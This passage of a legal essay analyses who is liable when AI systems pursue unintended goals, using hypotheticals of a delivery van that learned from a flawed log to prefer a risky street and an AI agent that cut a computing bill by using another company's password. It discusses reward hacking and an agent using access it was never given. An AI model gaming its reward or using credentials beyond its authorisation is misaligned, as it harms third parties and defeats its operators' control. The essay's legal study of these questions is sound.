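The largest American award so far involving driving software shows how a design claim can work. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Benavides Leon's boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

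The claimants alleged that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads Tesla had not designed it for, and because it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. They also alleged that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

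Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. The Chamber, a business lobby, opposes any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

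Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also supported Tesla's appeal. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to roughly $130 million.

The claimants' argument could be useful against a system that pursued an unintended goal, although Autopilot did not. They did not have to show how to build a better driving model, because part of the alleged defect was that Tesla let people use the existing one in the wrong places. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In the van case, the claimant could argue that the developer should have kept the van off streets with low sun until it had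 checked the log there.

Under the European directive, the victims could have recovered all of their compensation from Tesla if the court had found a defect that helped cause the crash, because McGee's fault would not have reduced Tesla's liability to them. Tesla could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive provides only for compensation, so the victims would not have received the $200 million.

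### When every copy has the goal and nobody knows a safer design

The van's developer could have prevented the problem by counting near misses properly. Suppose instead that the developer had rewarded safe driving itself, but every van still learned to prefer the sunny street, and no known training method would have prevented it. The preference would then be much less clearly a defect.

The best argument that the product was defective comes from an English case, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find it in a particular bag. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even if no one could have avoided the infection. The development-risk defence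 failed because the risk was already known. A cyclist could make the same argument about the van, because the public expects a van's choice of street to take account of cyclists' safety, and developers have known for years that training can produce unintended goals.

The developer would answer that infected bags differed from normal ones, whereas every van has the same preference, so there is no sound van to compare them with. The High Court's approach in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about metal hip implants, suits this argument. All such implants shed some metal debris, so the judge refused to treat that tendency as a defect in itself. The claimants had to show that the implant was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, taking account of how comparable implants performed, and they failed. If the vans injured far fewer cyclists than human drivers do, the developer could argue that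 they were as safe as the public was entitled to expect, despite that preference.

After a finding of defect, the company can keep selling the vans and include the cost of injuries in the price. Forcing it to stop would be a mistake when the alternative was more dangerous human drivers. Strict liability is meant to let sales continue while placing the cost of injuries on the business that profits from the vans, rather than on the cyclists they injure. The developer's best reply is that a delivery company with human drivers usually pays only when a driver is careless. Making companies pay for every injury caused by a driverless van's habits could therefore make the safer technology more expensive than the more dangerous one.

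Under the directive, the cyclist has the better argument, because the test is the safety the public can expect and the preamble places the risk of unexpected behaviour on the manufacturer. The outcome is less certain under British law because *Gee* gives the developer more arguments. In an American state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the developer would probably win if no such design existed. Those states make an exception for designs so unreasonable that nobody should sell them, but a van that is safer than human drivers would not qualify. Florida's highest court refused in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design, so a claimant there would have a better chance.

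Even so, cases with no safer design should be rarer than they first appear, because a product's design includes more than its trained model. A developer that cannot remove the preference through training may still be able to compare routes across the fleet, keep the vans off certain streets or have a person approve the routes. Any of these could count as a reasonable alternative design.

The development-risk defence will also help developers less often than they might hope, because it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect. A developer that knew its vans preferred the sunny street could not use the defence, even if it had no way to fix the problem. It would have to stop the vans from using the street or pay for the injuries.

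### Why the computing bill falls outside

Under the directive, the AI agent in the computing-bill case is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. The company that lost £400,000 still has no claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons and only for certain kinds of damage. The preamble expressly excludes pure economic loss. The table shows which losses each British or European regime covers.

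| Loss | EU directive | 1987 Act | Law Commission's main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new rules on psychiatric harm |
| Property with both private and business uses | Yes | Only if the owner uses it mainly privately | Yes |
| Property with only business uses | No | No | No change announced |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless people use the data for work | Probably not | Yes |
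| Pure economic loss | No | No | No change announced |

The directive covers a narrow range of losses, so whether anyone can claim can depend on what the agent damaged, even if its behaviour and unintended goal are the same. If the agent had overloaded and destroyed the company's machines, the company still could not claim under the directive, because the machines were business property. If it had deleted a customer's family photographs from those machines, the customer could claim the cost of recovering them.

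American product liability law generally excludes pure economic loss too. One reason is that financial losses can spread much further than physical ones. A fault in a widely used agent could cost thousands of businesses money on the same day, and then cost their customers money. The other reason is that businesses can supposedly protect themselves through contracts and insurance. Neither reason is very convincing here, because there is one victim with a known loss, and it had no contract with the firm or the developer because it had never dealt with either.

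Some proposals could narrow this gap. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced, counted financial injury as harm, although the company would still have to show that it was among those the bill allowed to sue. In Britain, the October 2026 budget promised a consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). Losses from such breaches are often purely financial. But the promise concerns insecure technology, so the new rules might make the software supplier of the company whose password was within reach liable, and not the agent's developer.

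## Claiming that someone was careless

A negligence claim depends on what people did, so it can succeed whether the AI agent is a product, a service or a program running on rented servers. But the claimant must prove that a particular person or company failed to take reasonable care, which a claim against the van's insurer or manufacturer does not require. A contract between the parties would usually settle who pays, but the cyclist has none with the van's developer, and the company that lost £400,000 in the computing-bill case has none with the firm or the agent's developer.

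English courts have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI. The fullest guide to how they might decide such cases is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of 7 July 2026, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that in the January 2026 draft this meant something able to produce outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The van and the AI agent both meet this definition, but a thermostat does not, because its maker fixed all its responses.

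### Who owed a duty of care

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when someone has been physically injured. Anyone who puts a vehicle on the road owes a duty to other road users, and manufacturers have owed a duty to the people who use their goods since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932. The van's developer and the delivery company would both struggle to deny that they owed the cyclist reasonable care.

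Liability is less certain for companies further up the supply chain. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce expects the developer of a narrowly targeted application to be liable for foreseeable harm. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The van's driving system has one job, so its developer cannot say that it did not know how people would use it. If that developer had adapted a general vision model, the company that made the vision model could make that argument more convincingly.

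It also matters whether a developer knows something that its customers cannot see. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The van's log poses a similar problem, because the delivery company cannot notice a near miss that the log left out.

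### What the developer had to foresee

In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp into the tent, and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because a child might foreseeably burn himself on an unattended lamp. The kind of harm must be foreseeable, even if the exact way it comes about is not.

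This rule greatly helps the cyclist, because hitting a cyclist is about the most foreseeable harm a delivery van can cause. The developer need not have foreseen that low sun would hide near misses from the log, or that the van would learn to prefer the street where this happened.

The developer would try to describe the harm more narrowly, as an injury caused by a preference that nobody gave the van. A similar argument succeeded in *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned another worker. A splash was foreseeable, but nobody knew that the cover would react chemically in the heat, and the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. Later courts have tended to describe harm more broadly. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and the boat fell on a 14-year-old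 who had jacked it up to repair it. The House of Lords held the council liable because it should have expected children to meddle with the boat and get hurt.

Foreseeability matters again when the court decides whether the developer was careless, and here the surprising mechanism helps the defence more. Anyone could see that the Post Office should not have left the lamps unattended, but a developer can hardly guard against a goal that no reasonable developer would have imagined. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce raised this difficulty in the draft when discussing AI that finds unexpected ways to achieve a specified objective, which is close to a definition of reward hacking.

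The cyclist can reply that developers have warned publicly about such behaviour for years. Google has described a model taking shortcuts during training, and OpenAI has helped to measure how far its own o3 model followed its grader's preferences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis written for state lawmakers, also described the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points. If lawmakers were reading about reward hacking in May 2025, a company that trains driving systems should have known about it too.

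These warnings establish that a careful developer should look for unintended goals, but they give little guidance on where to look. They are enough in the van case because the developer rewarded the van for a clean log, so the obvious check was whether a clean log meant safe driving. They would be less useful if the van had learned its goal from a coincidence in its training streets, because the developer would not have known which of countless coincidences mattered.

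Although a developer's published warnings become evidence against it, no longer publishing them would not help much, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have known, and other companies' warnings count. A clear warning to the delivery company could also protect the developer by showing that it took care. If the developer had told the delivery company to keep the van off streets with low sun and the company had ignored this, the company would be the more natural defendant.

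### Weighing the precaution against the risk

The best-known test for whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The bargee, who should have been looking after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person who omits a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. He thought that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

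In the American design claim, the van's preference caused £400,000 of injuries a year across the fleet. Correcting the log and retraining the vans would cost £100,000 and prevent those injuries. On those figures, a developer that knows about the preference is careless if it does not pay for the correction.

But the developer did not know before the collision whether its vans had such a preference, so the expected harm is £400,000 multiplied by the probability that they did. If that probability is 10 percent, the expected harm is £40,000, and spending £100,000 on a correction that is probably unnecessary looks excessive. The expected harm equals the cost of the correction when the probability is 25 percent.

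A cheaper option for the developer is to spend £10,000 comparing a sample of the log with street-camera footage, and to pay for the correction only if it finds that the log omits near misses. The table assumes that this check always detects the preference.

| Probability that the vans have the preference | Expected yearly harm | Cost of correcting without checking | Expected cost of checking first | Should the developer act? |
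|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £200,000 | £100,000 | £60,000 | Yes, and checking first is cheaper |
| 10% | £40,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 | Yes, but only by checking first |
| 1% | £4,000 | £100,000 | £11,000 | No |

At 10 percent, for example, checking first costs £10,000 plus a one-in-ten chance of another £100,000, or £20,000 on average. This is half the expected harm, so a developer that skipped the check was careless, even though the vans were probably fine.

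The probability is the hardest number to find because nobody keeps statistics on how often driving systems trained on an incomplete log learn to prefer the wrong street. If the cyclist's expert estimates 10 percent and the developer's expert estimates 1 percent, the formula gives opposite answers, and it can't determine which estimate is right.

A court can sometimes avoid choosing an exact probability. The £10,000 check is worth making if the probability is above about 3.3 percent, so the experts only need to argue about whether it exceeds that threshold. If searching the council's records for complaints from cyclists would have revealed the same problem for £1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3 percent. It therefore matters less that nobody knows the true probability when the check is cheaper.

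The size of the fleet also matters, because every van has learned the same preference. If the developer puts ten times as many vans on the road and the check and correction cost the same as before, the preference would cause £4 million of harm a year. The £10,000 check is then worth making at a probability of only about 0.26 percent. A developer that acted reasonably when testing a few vans could therefore be careless if it sells thousands with the same software after only the same tests.

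English judges seldom do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same things. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball in the road, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's crew let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire. The Privy Council held the charterers liable because the small risk of fire did not excuse them from stopping the leak, which would have been easy and would have saved them money.

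Even a developer with money for only one check should have started by comparing the log with street cameras. The log determined the reward, so an error in it could change what every van learned. The developer can fairly object that this check looks cheap only now that everyone knows the log was wrong. Beforehand, there may have been a hundred measurements that could have been wrong, and checking them all at £10,000 each would have cost £1 million. This is a good argument in many cases, but it is weaker here because the log mattered more than the other measurements.

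### What the delivery company should have done

The delivery company did not choose the reward and could not see inside the driving system. Mandagere explains that a court would ask what testing took place, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A company that bought an authorised van from an established developer and installed its updates would probably not be found careless.

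The delivery company's position would change if it had received information that the developer lacked. Suppose three cyclists had complained about close passes on the same street, and the company had sent each of them an apology without telling the developer. Passing on the complaints would have taken almost no effort, so the company would look careless. The developer might be careless too, if it had given its customers no way to report such complaints. If both were careless, the injured cyclist could recover the full loss from either company, and the two companies would divide it between themselves.

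### Proving that the carelessness caused the injury

The claimant must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The cyclist would have to show that a reasonable check would have revealed the missing near misses, that the developer would then have retrained the van, and that the retrained van would have been on another street that morning or would have slowed down in the glare. Each step has to be more likely than not.

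With a complete log, rerunning the van in a simulator could provide much of this proof. The Taskforce expects courts to accept such methods, and A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. But such experiments require material that the developer may have deleted or never collected.

The Taskforce suggests using *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) when a defendant's own breach has made the claim hard to prove. The employer had breached its duty to measure the noise on its ship, so a worker with hearing loss could not prove how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. This reasoning suits the van case well. If the developer should have recorded near misses in low sun, it should not benefit from the missing records.

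Science also sometimes cannot identify what caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed a cancer caused by asbestos after several employers had carelessly exposed them to it. Nobody could tell which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords allowed the workers to succeed by proving that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach. However, the courts have kept *Fairchild* within narrow limits and have not applied it outside personal injury. An unintended goal is also often easier to explain than the origin of a cancer, because an expert with the original system can rerun it.

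The final Statement also discusses harm to which several wrongdoers contributed. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a harmful threshold. Neither plant escapes liability because of the other's discharge, since each contributed materially to the damage. The same reasoning could apply when AI agents from two companies together overload and damage a machine that could have handled either one alone.

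### Whether the system's own learning breaks the chain

A careless defendant can escape liability if something else intervened and became the real cause of the harm. For example, a knife's manufacturer is usually not liable when a criminal decides to stab someone. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce uses this comparison for deliberate misuse of AI. A developer might still be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm people could do with it, though the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman think the knife comparison may understate the problem, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage.

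When a system pursues an unintended goal, there is no criminal to blame, so the developer would have to argue that the system itself intervened. In its draft, the Taskforce accepted that a system's learning of new behaviour could count as an intervening act, although it thought courts would be slow to say so. In response, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warned that this would leave a "justice gap". If the learning broke the chain of causation, the injured person could not recover from the people who had programmed the system and would have nobody else to sue. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) similarly warns that if AI can count as an intervening agent, companies could avoid liability by using it.

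The Association's objection is strongest when a system keeps learning after the developer has sold it. It is much weaker in the van case, because the developer ran the training and chose the reward, and the van learned its preference before it reached the road. It would be odd to treat the foreseeable result of that training as an outside event that relieved the developer of responsibility.

The final Statement compares autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons conclude that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer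 is to be liable. A&O Shearman point to another passage, where the Taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

Both readings can be right. When a system needs no human help, its user does little that a court could criticise, so the developer is the main candidate for blame. But greater autonomy can also make it harder for the developer to foresee what the system will do. The exception for unforeseeable acts could therefore recreate the gap that worries the Association, even if no court holds that learning breaks the chain of causation. That will depend on how broadly judges describe "acts of the kind". A judge who describes the van's act as dangerous driving will find it foreseeable, but one who describes it as preferring streets with gaps in their records might accept that the developer could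 not have foreseen it.

### Judging the machine's conduct

Some scholars would rather ask whether the machine behaved acceptably. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, based on the idea that an AI program is a risky agent acting for the people who design, deploy and use it. Those people would have to reduce the risk by a reasonable amount, which includes asking whether to use AI for the job at all.

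This proposal would affect negligence claims less than claims such as deceit, because negligence already uses an objective standard. The cyclist would still have to show that the developer could reasonably have done more to reduce the risk, so the log and the £10,000 check would remain relevant.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) goes further and compares the machine's act, rather than its design, with what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott wants the law to encourage machines that are safer than people, so a manufacturer that can prove its machine is safer than a reasonable person would be liable only when the machine acts negligently, not whenever it is defective. Abbott also expects that courts will eventually judge people by the standard of a reasonable computer. The Taskforce already accepts the milder claim that professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI when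 a competent colleague would have.

Under Abbott's test, if the van drove into the glare at normal speed, the cyclist would win easily without anyone needing to examine the reward, because a reasonable driver would have slowed down. If the van was travelling slowly and the cyclist swerved in front of it, the cyclist would probably lose. A reasonable driver might have taken either street, so the van's act looks innocent even though its reason for choosing the street was bad. Like the British rules on traffic infractions, the test is good at identifying bad driving but often misses a bad goal behind ordinary driving.

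Abbott's test works better for the computing-bill case. A reasonable employee told to cut a firm's computing bill would not use another company's password, so the agent's act falls short of the human standard, whatever training produced it. Abbott meant the test to relax strict liability for manufacturers, but in England it could help claimants harmed by pure software, who probably cannot claim under strict liability anyway.

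### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46* and comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

In the best-known attempt at something like this defence, Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with such an argument, so the bill was mainly a precaution.

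Under the law, the claimant must still prove duty, breach, causation and loss, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The version the Assembly passed did not include these exceptions. The Assembly's privacy committee, drawing on the judiciary committee's analysis, had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence, and the Senate added the exceptions in September 2025.

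If the van had hit the cyclist in Los Angeles, the developer could not tell the jury that the van had chosen the street by itself and that nobody else was responsible. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the van's preference, which is the most important argument in a case about an unintended goal. The law may be most useful for stopping a developer from treating the machine's own decision as an intervening act, which would remove much of the danger that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers identified in England. But a defendant may still offer evidence on causation, so the courts will have to decide how far the ban goes.

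### The European directive that never passed

The European Union considered giving claimants more help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the directive covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Claimants would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but under certain conditions the court would then have presumed that this fault caused the AI's behaviour, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

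In the van case, the cyclist might have had to prove only that the developer carelessly relied on an incomplete log and that the van's behaviour caused the injury. The developer would then have had to prove that its carelessness did not lead to that behaviour. This would have spared the cyclist some of the most expensive expert evidence.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal affected companies more than injured people, who have similar presumptions under the product liability directive. That directive compensates only natural persons, whereas the withdrawn proposal would have covered businesses too. A business harmed by a careless developer must now rely on national law. Whether it can recover a loss like the computing bill may depend heavily on the country, because French law has no general bar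 on claims for pure economic loss, while German law usually excludes such losses from ordinary claims for carelessness.

### Why careless people may not owe the computing bill

The company that lost £400,000 could probably show that someone was careless. The firm using the agent gave it an open-ended instruction and let it start jobs on any machine it could reach. Requiring a person to approve any new supplier would have taken very little effort. The agent's developer could have tested whether it used passwords that nobody had given it. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, neither the firm nor the developer could easily argue that an agent's unauthorised use of someone else's machines was unforeseeable.

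The difficulty is establishing a duty of care, because English law does not generally require people to take care to avoid causing strangers pure economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a steelworks. The owners recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit they would have made on it. They did not recover the £1,767 of profit they lost by being unable to melt more metal until the power came back. The contractors' carelessness caused both losses, but the larger one did not result from damage to the owners' property.

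The main exception applies when the defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as an accountant does when advising a client. The firm and the agent's developer had never dealt with the company that owned the machines, so neither had assumed responsibility towards it. Sending out safety updates would not change this, because the updates went to the developer's customers. California law gives a similar result. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak claim in negligence for purely financial losses, and Assembly Bill 316 does not change that rule.

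The result would be different if the agent's jobs had overheated and destroyed the machines. The company could then claim in negligence for the machines, even though the European product directive excludes business property, and for profits lost because of the damage. The court might reduce the award if the company had carelessly left the password within reach. If an employee of the firm had carelessly written the instruction, the firm would be liable for that employee's carelessness, although it cannot be vicariously liable for the agent itself.

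As the facts stand, the company may do better with a claim that does not depend on carelessness. The firm received computing it had not paid for, and the English law of unjust enrichment can require someone to pay for a benefit gained at another's expense. The company could then claim the value of the computing the firm used, which may be less than £400,000. It could not bring this claim against the developer, because the developer did not receive the computing, even if the developer's choice of reward taught the agent to behave as it did.

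## Answering for the agent as for an employee, an animal or a dangerous activity

An employer often has to pay for harm its employees cause, even if it took every reasonable care. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer without proving that the employer did anything wrong. This is vicarious liability, and it would greatly help the company that lost £400,000 in the computing-bill case, because the company would not have to prove that the firm had supervised its agent badly. It might also avoid the rule against recovering pure economic loss, because that rule mainly limits claims for carelessness, and a human employee who knowingly used another company's password would have interfered with its machines deliberately.

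### Whether the agent was doing its job

An employer is liable only for wrongs closely connected with the employee's job, but these can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver swung his bus across the road to block a rival's, although the company had given its drivers a card forbidding this. The company was still liable, because the driver was trying to win passengers for it, which was part of his job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), Andrew Skelton, an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket, had the task of sending payroll data to its outside auditors, and also published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta.

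American law draws a similar line. Arbel and colleagues cite the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of case law, which places an act outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

An unintended goal is not necessarily private just because nobody asked for it. Nobody asked the bus driver to block the road either. In the computing-bill case, using the password lowered the firm's bill, which was the task the firm had set. On this reading, the agent resembles the bus driver, and the firm would have to pay even if it had expressly forbidden the agent to use other people's passwords.

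The firm would reply that the agent was pursuing a low figure on an invoice, whatever the consequences for the firm, and so was more like Skelton. I think this reading is weaker. An employee who broke the rules to earn a bonus for low bills would also have a private motive, but a court would probably still treat them as doing the firm's work badly. The firm's reply would be much stronger if the agent had used the machines to work out how its developer scored it, with no effect on the bill. Investigators could test the firm's reply by rerunning the agent in a setting where using the password no longer saves the firm money. If the agent still uses it, it was probably not doing the firm's work.

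Under this rule, the further an agent's goal strays from its task, the less likely the deployer is to be liable for the result. Some American judges have avoided this problem by asking whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the employer's activity. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returned to his ship in a floating dry dock and, for no apparent reason, opened valves that let water into the dock. Although flooding the dock served no purpose of the Coast Guard, the court held the government liable because sailors foreseeably come back drunk and cause damage. By the same reasoning, pursuing the wrong goal is a characteristic risk of using agents that learned from rewards.

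The developer might have to share the loss with the deployer. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant flooded a factory by crawling through ducting and breaking a sprinkler. The Court of Appeal held both the assistant's employer and a second company vicariously liable, because the second company's fitter was also supervising the work. An AI agent similarly follows both the developer's standing instructions and the deployer's daily ones.

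### Why English law rejects the comparison

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that, in England, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI agent because it is not a legal person. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the Taskforce's statement, explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable if a human employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

That is probably correct as a description of the law, but it can leave a firm better off if it replaces an employee with an agent. If an employee had used the password to cut the bill, the firm would probably have to pay. Parliament could remove the difference by making deployers liable for an agent's acts as if an employee had done them. It would also have to set a standard for judging those acts, and the obvious choice would be the conduct of a reasonable employee.

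The Taskforce's final statement recognises one kind of liability for others that does not require the AI to be a person. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from them afterwards. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

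Such duties are rare. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old who suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for the contractor's negligence, because the school had taken charge of the child and then outsourced part of its own task. Prisons and care homes can owe similar duties. The cyclist had no such relationship with the delivery company, nor did the owner of the machines have one with the firm. A worker hit by the van at the company's depot would have a better claim, because employers must provide a safe system of work.

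Unintended goals may also expose a gap in the NHS example. The rule in *Woodland*, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin state it, requires the contractor to have been negligent. If a diagnostic tool learned a goal that no reasonable developer could have discovered, neither the trust nor the developer would have been negligent, and it isn't clear that the patient would win.

### What the Air Canada and Workday rulings decided

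Two North American cases often come up in discussions of whether AI can be an "agent" in the legal sense, but neither treated software as an employee.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline itself liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a bereavement discount. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

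In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' employer, but in July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. The judge did find it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their usual task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* says that being an agent was enough to bring Workday within the federal statutes' definition of an employer.

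In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed collectively, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can contest this after the parties exchange evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in the state. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

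The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, a company, and the ruling concerns the supplier's own liability. *Moffatt* concerns the liability of the business that used the software. Neither case helps the owner of the machines much. Unlike Moffatt, who relied on the chatbot, the owner did not rely on anything the firm's agent told it, and no discrimination statute covers the agent's developer.

### Dangerous animals and dangerous activities

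Animals, like AI agents, act unpredictably and can't be sued, so in that respect they are a closer comparison than employees. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does, even if that particular animal is tame. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), decided under the similar older law, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which injured two performers. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus had to pay because elephants as a species count as dangerous.

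For ordinary species, the keeper is liable only if the animal had a dangerous characteristic that the keeper knew about. That characteristic must be unusual in the species, or appear only at particular times or in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three terrified horses broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable because they knew that horses can bolt when badly frightened.

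A legislature that wanted a similar rule for AI would have to decide whether a learned agent is more like an elephant or a horse. If all such agents counted as dangerous, like elephants, a firm would be liable even the first time a previously well-behaved agent caused harm. Under the rule for horses, the firm in the computing-bill case would pay only if it knew that the agent sometimes used passwords it had found. That seems fairer to the firm, but it would reward firms for not testing their agents. A better version would also count what the developer knew, since every copy of an agent has the same tendencies and the developer sees reports from all its customers. The Animals Act is not a model for this, because it makes keepers liable but not breeders.

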